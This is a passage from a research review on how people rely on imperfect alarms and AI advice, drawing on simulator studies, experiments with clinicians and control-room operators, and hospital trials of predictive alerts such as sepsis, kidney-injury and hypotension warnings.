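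According to Meyer's theory, false alarms should not affect reliance. This aid never missed an event, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But their joystick tracking suffered even before any alert, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses reduced only reliance, as the theory predicts. Dixon and colleagues propose that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

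They offer another explanation, which may be the better one. The aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect an alert within seconds and expect to have to verify it. Students may have looked at the gauge in advance to prepare for an alarm, rather than because they distrusted the aid's silence. A nurse has no such reason to check in advance when a hospital alert appears a few times a month.

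*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports results closer to the theory. In the experiment, 125 people searched images for threats while also doing a tracking task. Schuler varied how often alerts were correct and how often silence was correct across five conditions. With feedback after each trial, participants adjusted to the two separately and moved towards the best strategy with experience. Wiczorek and colleagues found that false alarms did affect reliance, so the experiments disagree. The result probably depends on how often the system sounds and how quickly people learn that it was wrong.

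More false alarms do not always make performance worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch for aircraft on a collision course while doing a tracking task. The alert was right 75% of the time in both experiments, but it gave equal numbers of false alarms and misses in the first and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at tracking. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within a single group, because the results come from two separate experiments. A plausible explanation is that the alert was a prediction, and the longer a pilot waited, the clearer it became whether two aircraft would really meet. Some delay after an alert can therefore be useful if the event is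 far enough away.

In the drone and gauge experiments, the researchers told participants beforehand whether to expect false alarms or misses, so the slow responses may reflect what participants had heard about the aid as much as their experience with it. Both experiments are evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, but not of alarm fatigue, because neither compared new and experienced users of the same system.

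### Matching, all-or-nothing and the reluctant criterion

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none of them.

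Later work found the opposite pattern. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, with PPVs from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms, most either followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. Participants ignored that many only when the PPV was 50% or less. When they could look at the underlying data, both extremes became less common, except when the system was least reliable. A nurse's sepsis alert that is right one time in five has a PPV of 20%, well within the range where some participants who couldn't check the alarms ignored nearly all of them.

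An average response rate doesn't show which strategy people use. Schuler also combined 22 earlier studies and found that for every 10-point rise in PPV, people followed about 7% more of all alerts without checking. The average will rise this way if each person matches probabilities, but also if each person follows either all alerts or none and a few more switch to following all of them at each step. A hospital with a 40% response rate would need one remedy if each staff member answers two alerts in five, and a different one if some staff answer every alert and the rest answer none.

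People who have some evidence of their own should shift their criterion in response to an aid, but when the aid is good they usually shift it too little. Dixon and colleagues gave one group of students a perfect aid and told them it was perfect. These students still contradicted it on about 4% of alerts and 7% of silent trials, and they were not statistically better at distinguishing failures from normal readings than students without an aid. Some of these errors may have been slips of the finger, but Douer and Meyer found the same tendency in a classification task, where participants with poor abilities relied too little on a system that was much better than they were.

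Reviewing earlier experiments, Wickens and Colcombe note that when an aid's reliability falls below about 75%, people may keep using it even though they would do better to ignore it. Together, these findings suggest that people treat good and bad systems too much alike, so they rely too little on the good ones and too much on the bad ones.

### Is there a threshold at 70%?

The best-known number in this research is a reliability of 0.70, below which an imperfect aid seemed to be worse than none. It comes from a synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), which collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. The comparisons came from 20 studies according to the abstract, or 16 according to a later re-analysis. Each comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened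 it and 0 if neither, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels. The line of best fit through these scores crossed zero at 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped seven studies, mostly because these had no proper comparison with unaided people, and added three. They also replaced the scores with effect size *d*, the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the fitted line was

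*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which gives zero at 0.65. That looks like confirmation, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only a quarter of the variation. One visual-search aid with a reliability of 67% improved performance by about three standard deviations, while a drone aid at 64% made it worse.

All the negative results came from two studies by the Illinois group, one of which was the experiment with 32 students and the mental-arithmetic gauge. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, no crossover could be calculated, because every remaining aid helped or made no difference. In both studies, the aided task competed with others for attention. Whenever the aided task was the only one, people did better with the aid, even in a search task where only 23% of its alerts were right.

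Onnasch and colleagues tested an alarm that was 68.75% reliable, just below the supposed threshold of 0.70. Students who had the alarm still detected more faults than students who did not, but they looked at the gauges just as much. A more believable version of the 0.70 claim is that somewhere around that level, in a busy simulator, an aid stops reducing the work of monitoring, though it may still improve the results.

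In Schuler's synthesis, people switched from mostly checking alerts to mostly following them without a check at a PPV of about 70%. They made the same switch for silence when it was right about 60% of the time. The data on checking came from only three studies for alerts and two for silence. Both figures describe people's behavior and don't show whether the aid improves their performance, so the similarity between the 70% figure and Wickens and Dixon's 0.70 may be a coincidence.

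The 0.70 figure therefore does not hold as a general threshold. Even if it did, it would be a poor guide for hospitals, because reliability counts the absence of an alert as correct whenever no event occurs. The ward model with a PPV of 14% classifies 898 of 1,000 patients correctly, a reliability of 90%. A system that never gave an alert would score 98%. If the hospital left out the patients who were correctly given no alert, the model's score would fall to about 14%.

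Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with Conflict Probe, software that warns air-traffic controllers of aircraft that may come too close within the next 20 minutes. It met their threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, but not when they counted none. They then tried PPV and found no reliable relationship between PPV and how much an aid helped.

### From the simulator to the ward

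Most of the participants were students. Those in the Illinois experiments earned $9 an hour, and in one experiment the screen turned red when they made a mistake. Professionals know more and have far more to lose. In field records, for instance, air-traffic controllers kept responding to true alerts despite receiving many false ones. But expertise is not complete protection, since some pilots left failing automation switched on.

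Event rates differ even more. Skitka's students dealt with 100 events in just over an hour, and the gauge in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues failed on every second trial. A San Diego emergency nurse received fewer than two sepsis alerts a month, which leaves little chance to learn how often the system is right. If the results from Mackworth and Wolfe apply, misses should also be harder to notice than in a simulator. However, two alerts a month can hardly interrupt work as much as 72 alarms in 40 minutes did.

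The experiments also lasted only hours, so they could show people forming a habit of not looking, but not how that habit changes after a year of night shifts or a serious missed event.

The hardest difference to allow for between these experiments and real workplaces is how easily people can check an alert. In nearly all of these simulators, someone who doubted an alert could look at a gauge and know within seconds whether it was true. A nurse who examines a patient after a sepsis alert may find nothing wrong, and the patient may still develop sepsis three hours later. A grid operator can repeat a calculation of tomorrow's line loadings but can't observe tomorrow's weather in advance. Someone who ignores a predictive alert may be skipping a check that wouldn't have settled whether it was true, a choice the students in these experiments didn't face.

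## Experiments with clinicians and control-room operators given machine advice

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed intensive-care patients from their records, with help from software whose predictions were sometimes badly wrong. Few experiments test warnings of deterioration in this way. Most experiments that give clinicians wrong advice use medical images or ask for a diagnosis, and control-room experiments seldom include wrong advice.

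### A deterioration warning that misleads

Each participant reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who turned out to need emergency care and low concern for the others. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, it also showed a percentage risk of an emergency, annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

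Participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones, so the harm at one extreme was nearly twice the benefit at the other. The percentages are based on a score built from the concern ratings and aren't comparable with accuracy figures from other experiments. They are also a poor guide to the average effect on a ward, because they come from the two ends of the range.

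Participants working alone easily judged some patients on whom the algorithm performed poorly. But when they saw misleading predictions for those same patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The wrong predictions removed the participants' advantage over the algorithm, even though a nurse and a model with different weaknesses should in theory do better together than either does alone.

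Morey and colleagues found that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants interpreted the data, rather than participants simply handing over the decision. If so, a nurse who sees a low predicted risk might attribute a rising pulse to pain and still believe they had assessed the patient properly.

Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The study included twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether people who do this work every day are harder to mislead.

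### Wrong advice on scans

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, offers more evidence about experience. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to give the radiologists confidence in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

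| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers interpreted about 80% of images correctly when the machine's suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. They would have got much the same result by accepting four suggestions in five without looking at the image. Very experienced readers added some judgement of their own but still misread more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion.

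These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was only a harmless variation in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

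Only nine readers were split by experience, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the pattern. Still, both experiments suggest that experience gives some protection. Morey and colleagues, however, write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. These views could both be right if experience protects people mainly when they can form a firm opinion of their own. A senior radiologist can often do that from the image, but a set of vital signs may give an equally senior nurse much less information.

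Warning people about the system doesn't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Skitka's students had done much the same, although they knew their flight-simulator aid could fail.

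People also change their minds for different reasons, which accuracy scores don't capture. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and a similar number said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who changes their confidence for that reason has learned nothing new about the image, but may be less willing to reconsider the reading.

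### Explanations and wrong advice

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing clinicians how software reached its predictions makes them less likely to follow wrong ones. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, as The Hospitalist reported. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from systematically biased models.

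The explanations highlighted what the model had used in the patient's images, so they should have revealed when a model was biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that used low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on why someone can't breathe.

Predictions and explanations from the standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. If the two effects simply add up, a model that behaved like the biased ones in more than about 28% of cases would leave clinicians worse off than no model at all. That threshold leaves a good product a generous margin, but if the bias concentrates errors in one group of patients, such as the very old,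 accuracy could improve overall while those patients received worse care.

Similarly, in the nursing experiment, adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Annotations on their own moved participants' judgements in the same direction as predictions, but less strongly.

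One likely reason is that an explanation gives a busy person more to interpret. To catch a model's error from a highlighted X-ray, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realize that the model's answer was based on something irrelevant, discard that answer and start again. A clinician who already finds the answer plausible has little reason to do this.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from several fields and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable, but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Complicated explanations, and sometimes very simple ones, can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Making people put more effort into verification worked better. Favourable comments from hospital staff about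 an explanation are therefore poor evidence that it will help them catch mistakes.

### Alarms and AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Research on control rooms has concentrated on whether support helps people deal with a fault. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They divided them into four groups and analysed data from 87. Each group had one more kind of support than the one before it:

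| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unprioritised | Paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | Paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

All participants dealt with the same three faults. Two affected the pressure in a methanol tank and set off few alarms. The hardest was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. In group 4, the software detected each fault early, described its likely consequences, and gave a shortened procedure for the current situation.

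Prioritising the alarms made little difference to how people handled the tank faults, but during the flood, fewer people with prioritised alarms let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm. People given AI recommendations reacted faster, recovered faster and performed better overall on both tank faults than people with on-screen procedures alone. During the flood, they acknowledged more alarms but did not control the reactor significantly better.

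The benefit of prioritised alarms is the less certain of these findings. Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 statistical tests for each pair of groups, so one or two differences would probably look significant by chance, and the difference in errors during the flood was only just significant (p = 0.034). The improvements in speed with AI were far too large to dismiss as chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that correct recommendations help with simple faults, but no clear evidence that they help when operators are overwhelmed and would most want them.

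In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed that many participants ignored the AI. Several did not notice its suggestions straight away, and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to.

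The same research team compared 47 people with and without AI support on this simulator. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found that the support improved performance and reduced workload. They warn that it may also encourage over-reliance and reduce situational awareness, an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. But they report in the abstract that situational awareness increased, so the warning is a reasonable concern more than a result. To detect over-reliance, they would have needed to see what people did when the software was wrong, which comparing people with and without support doesn't show.

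### One participant and seven grid contingencies

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran one of the few experiments on machine advice for contingency analysis, with a single participant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes the experiment but is mainly about how to run such a test. Over three part-days in a replica control room, the participant resolved seven contingencies on a standard model of a small grid, both with and without a neural-network tool called ACAT. The tool recommended corrective actions as text on a large monitor, and the participant was free to ignore them.

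ACAT, an early prototype of a tool that advises grid operators, recommended load shedding (cutting customers off) far too readily. Operators treat that as a last resort, and the operator in this experiment resolved every contingency without it. The tool also identified places by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. He took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, and about twice as long in one. In five scenarios, his average trust in the tool was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures.

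He may have trusted ACAT too little. In a scenario where a transformer failed, his solution with ACAT required smaller changes to the grid than his solution without it, but he still rated ACAT below the procedures. He had already solved that scenario once without ACAT, though, so practice may explain the improvement.

Another of his mistakes had little to do with the quality of the advice. On the study console, where operators test plans before using them, he found a solution that removed every violation. He then skipped one of its steps on the simulated live system because he was confident it was unnecessary, and some violations remained. Checking a plan with software doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, since the operator can still carry out a different plan.

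This pilot comes closest to showing how someone running a grid responds to bad advice. The participant rejected the advice, but it called for unnecessary load shedding, a mistake that a trained person can easily spot. A grid equivalent of the believable but wrong mammogram ratings would be a switching plan that looks sensible but has a hidden flaw. The participant also had to learn an unfamiliar network, so his opinion of the tool can't be separated from the effort of learning it, and another person might have behaved differently.

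### What the GridOptions test measured

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of TenneT's GridOptions tool with all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators. The researchers met each operator in the control room and went through 11 small tasks. Four operators completed everything without help, two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average task-success score was 90 out of 100. The average score on a trust and acceptance questionnaire was 69, which Viebahn and colleagues describe as moderate.

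The operators also found the tool easy to use, with a usability score of 92 and a workload score of zero. Those figures come from only three people, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did very well on the tasks.

Viebahn and colleagues say that GridOptions limits both over-reliance and under-reliance. They argue that a single recommendation invites the operator to accept or reject it, while a table of plans with evidence for and against each one makes the operator think. This is plausible, but their test couldn't show whether it is true. A test can detect over-reliance only when the advice is worse than it looks, and they acknowledge that none of the scenarios contained a poor plan. An operator who picked the first reasonable plan could have scored the same as one who weighed every plan carefully.

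The trust score of 69 is also hard to interpret, because whether it is too high or too low depends on how often the tool's plans are good, and the questionnaire asked about attitudes to AI, not about any particular plan. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, opening a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew what the actions were. This saves time when the plan is good, but when the plan is bad, they could miss the step where they would have noticed the problem.

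Another weakness of a table of options as a safeguard is that every plan in it depends on the same forecast and network model. At the start of each session, the operator chooses which day and version of the data to load, and that choice determines everything the tool then shows. If the data are wrong, all the options may be wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

TenneT could test the claim by adding flawed plans to a simulation and showing half the operators the table and the other half a single recommendation. The small number of users makes this difficult. With four operators on each display and one flawed plan, the result would be statistically significant only if everyone in one group caught the flaw and everyone in the other missed it. Giving each operator several flawed plans would help, though operators who had found one would start looking for more. TenneT could also recruit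 operators from other companies.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) repeats the claim about reliance and proposes a version in which operators can set constraints and ask for new plans. That might keep operators more involved, but it also needs to be tested with bad advice.

Medical devices go through similar usability tests. In *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction*, 22 intensive-care nurses completed 90% of their tasks on a monitor that predicts cardiac arrest, but only 45% of them managed to set the severity limit, because the button was hard to see. Such tests are good at finding serious design faults like this one. Their tasks follow the normal use of the device, so a high score means that people can operate it, but they may still believe it when it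 is wrong.

### Are operators harder to mislead than clinicians?

Differences in study design may explain why clinicians appeared to trust machine advice too much and control-room operators too little. Radiologists and nursing students followed wrong advice on cases they could have judged correctly, but researchers had deliberately made some of that advice wrong and believable. In the control-room studies, people in the simulated plant went back to their procedures, and the participant in the grid pilot avoided ACAT. They mostly turned away from tools that were awkward to use or seemed to conflict with their instructions, problems that would put off a doctor as well.

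One good reason to expect operators and clinicians to differ is that control rooms have written procedures for many faults, so operators can check the software's advice against them. Amazu's participants noticed conflicts because both sets of instructions were on the screen. Nurses have no equivalent document for checking a prediction that a particular patient will deteriorate in the next four hours.

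This protection is weaker for the tools that grid operators are now starting to use. A switching plan for tomorrow afternoon may be new, with no written procedure to compare it with. In that respect, choosing among computed plans may be closer to reading a mammogram with a suggested rating than to following a procedure in a chemical plant. Any estimate of how often grid operators would accept a believable but flawed plan therefore comes from medicine, where the figures vary too much between tasks to transfer directly.

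### What simulations leave out

As in the laboratory experiments, researchers made machine errors and illness unusually common. Dratsch's system was wrong on nearly a third of the later mammograms, and Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used one cancer for every healthy case to study how radiologists behave when cancer is common. In real screening, where nearly every image is normal, radiologists would probably miss more cancers, as people do with other rare targets, but it is harder to predict whether they would also accept more wrong advice.

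Like the laboratory experiments, these were too short to show alarm fatigue. They also couldn't show whether months of use would make a nurse more dependent on a model or better at recognising where it tends to fail.

The nursing students also saw only numbers in the written cases and had no chance to notice grey skin or confused speech, so the experiment may exaggerate how easily a prediction misleads a nurse at the bedside. It may also understate this, because participants could give each case their full attention while a ward nurse has several other patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic experiment, in which intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin in a simulation suite and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for six patients with sepsis, with AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe. But the doctors knew that each patient had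 sepsis, so the experiment concerned treatment rather than whether to believe a warning.

Almost everyone in these experiments also worked alone. The Pacific Northwest laboratory used one participant instead of the usual control-room team, partly because of Covid restrictions. In practice, a nurse passes a sepsis alert to a doctor, and a grid operator arranges switching with colleagues. A colleague may catch a mistake, but is less likely to after seeing the same prediction.

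## Trials of predictive alerts on hospital wards and in operating theatres

An alert can save a life only if the prediction is right, someone changes the patient's care because of it, and the change helps. As a rough calculation:

Fall in mortality = share of at-risk patients flagged × share of those whose care changes × fall in their risk of dying

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis, the alert changes care for 20% of those, and the change lowers their risk of dying by 5 percentage points. Mortality then falls by 0.8 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.8 points, minus any harm from treating people who didn't need it. If any of the three numbers is close to zero, a trial will find no benefit. To learn why, researchers must also measure how accurate the alerts were and how staff responded.

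### Kidney-injury alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. An alert for it is strictly an alarm rather than a prediction, because the blood test is already abnormal, but hospitals have tested these alerts unusually well. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a clinician opened the chart of a patient who met the standard definition of the condition, software randomly assigned the patient to a pop-up message or to no visible alert. The message linked to a list of suitable tests but gave no advice specific to the patient.

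Of the 6,030 patients, 21.3% in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% in the usual-care group. False alarms can't explain the lack of benefit, because only 11 patients turned out not to have kidney injury. Staff also noticed the alerts, ordering intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group, and recording the diagnosis more often in the alert group. But they called in kidney specialists equally often for both groups.

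At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those receiving usual care (59 deaths and 33). A gap this large would rarely occur by chance in a single comparison (p = 0.003). The death rate at these hospitals two years before the trial was also 8.6%, so the rate in the usual-care group was not unusually low. However, Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after the trial, and six hospitals can be grouped in many ways. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, though the difference was not significant. Wilson and colleagues treat the deaths as a reason for further research, which seems right, but they also conclude that their assumption of minimal risk was wrong.

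The researchers then looked for how the message could have caused deaths. Extra fluids, medicines, specialist consultations and the type of clinician who saw the alert did not explain the difference. The number of other alerts did not explain it either, which is some evidence against alarm fatigue, though a count of alerts doesn't measure how fatigued staff were. The message may have distracted staff from more important care, or led them to act when no action was needed.

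A more specific alert did somewhat better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts for patients taking medicines that can worsen kidney injury. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that among more than 5,000 patients, clinicians stopped significantly more of these medicines when they saw the alert, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which covered 13 studies of kidney alerts, found less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but no reduction in deaths.

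### Sepsis warnings

SCREEN, a trial of sepsis warnings in five Saudi hospitals, was ten times as large as the kidney trial. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the warnings, in random order. At first, the software hid the warnings on all 45 wards. It then turned them on for five wards at a time, usually at two-month intervals. A simple rule triggered a warning when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours.

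Nurses acknowledged warnings for 73% of flagged patients and doctors for 72%, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial. Within 12 hours of a warning, 14.4% of flagged patients received fluids when staff could see the warning, compared with 6.8% when they could not.

Among all 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital when the warnings were visible and 3.1% when they were hidden. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible warnings (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment matters because most patients with visible warnings in a stepped-wedge trial are admitted later in the study, and this trial ran through the Covid pandemic. Of the patients with visible warnings, 11.8% had Covid on admission, compared with 5.2% of those with hidden warnings, and more had weakened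 immune systems. Similar death rates among sicker patients could well mean that the warnings helped, but the estimated size of the benefit depends on how well the statistical model removed the effects of the pandemic.

A 15% reduction in deaths also looks large for the amount of extra treatment. The summary reports one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 in total, but the visible warnings led to early fluids for only about 330 extra patients. To explain the whole reduction, fluids would have had to save more than four in ten of those patients. Faster antibiotics and closer observation may have contributed. Patients with visible warnings also had more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause, and more of them started dialysis or similar treatment. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest increased too, although another summary, *Electronic Sepsis Screening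 and Mortality*, notes that actual arrests may not have increased.

Randomised trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts have been much smaller. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a Thai trial with 574 patients in which the alert increased the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The hospital had little delay to remove, since the median time to antibiotics was 50 minutes without the alert and 46 with it. In another trial, with 598 emergency patients, a warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist shortened the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. It also increased the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days from 22.5 to 24.1. Because the trial tested the warning and the message together, the pharmacist's involvement may explain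 as much of the improvement as the model does.

Other trials found different effects on patient outcomes. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, reports that Shimabukuro and colleagues found lower mortality with machine-learning sepsis monitoring, while Scott and colleagues found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. Shimabukuro's trial had only 142 patients.

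### A coloured icon based on nurses' concern

A far larger randomised trial found fewer deaths with a machine-learning warning that uses no pop-up. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested a model that looks for signs of worry in nurses' records, in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes before their vital signs have changed much. Every hour, the model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in.

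Two American health systems randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive-care units to display the icon and 37 to usual care for a year. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. Patients in units with the icon had a 36% lower risk of dying at any given time than those in usual-care units (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and they went home sooner. They were also 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

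The extra transfers may be how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients while there was still time to help. But they also make the death figures harder to interpret, because Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first serious event. Their figures of 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without it include only patients for whom death was that first event. A patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there would count as a transfer, not as a death. If the icon increased transfers, the difference in recorded deaths could therefore overstate the number of lives it saved. A count of all deaths in hospital, including those that followed another serious event, would show by how much.

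SCREEN and CONCERN have one advantage over the kidney trial for studying over-reliance, because they followed patients who triggered no warning as well as those who did. The kidney trial enrolled only patients who met the alert criteria, so it couldn't detect neglect of anyone else. If nurses had started to neglect patients with a green icon, any deaths that resulted would have reduced the measured benefit. Some harm of this kind could still have occurred despite the overall benefit. To detect it, researchers would have to compare deaths among patients the model had rated low-risk, with and without the display.

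### Treating low blood pressure before it occurs

Acting on a prediction should be easier in an operating theatre than on a ward, because the anaesthetist is beside the patient and can treat a problem within minutes. The Hypotension Prediction Index estimates the chance that a patient's mean arterial pressure will soon fall below 65 mmHg. Pressure below that level, especially for long periods, can damage the heart, kidneys and brain. *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* reports that the software uses 23 features of the arterial pressure wave, and that early validation studies found sensitivity and specificity above 80% up to 15 minutes ahead.

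Patients spend less time with low blood pressure when anaesthetists use the hypotension prediction index. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (2025) combined 11 randomised trials with 789 patients and found that patients averaged 16 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg and about three fewer episodes. Whether they recover better is much less clear. *Year in Review 2025*, a review of anaesthesia research, describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues with 150 lung-surgery patients. In one group, when the index reached 70%, anaesthetists followed set steps to choose between fluids, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat and drugs that tighten blood vessels. This group had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure, but 5 of 75 patients developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care, which is too few cases to show whether using the index helped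 or harmed the kidneys.

Researchers also disagree about whether the index adds anything to the blood pressure already on the monitor. A patient at 68 mmHg is more likely to fall below 65 soon than one at 90, so an ordinary alarm set at 72 would also predict many episodes. A validation study can make the index look better than it is if the patients who stay stable all have pressures well above 65, because almost any method can then tell them apart from the patients who become hypotensive. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, note that the reliability of earlier validation studies is debated and that it is unclear whether current pressure could predict hypotension just as well. A fair comparison has to consider warning time, PPV and missed episodes together, since raising the alarm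 threshold gives more warning but also more false alarms.

Most trials can't show whether the predictions themselves help, because patients in the index group often get more than a prediction. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* reports a trial of caesarean sections with 96 women in the analysis. The index group had much less low blood pressure and less nausea, but they also wore a finger cuff that measures pressure continuously, while the control group had standard non-invasive monitoring. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing a fall in pressure sooner.

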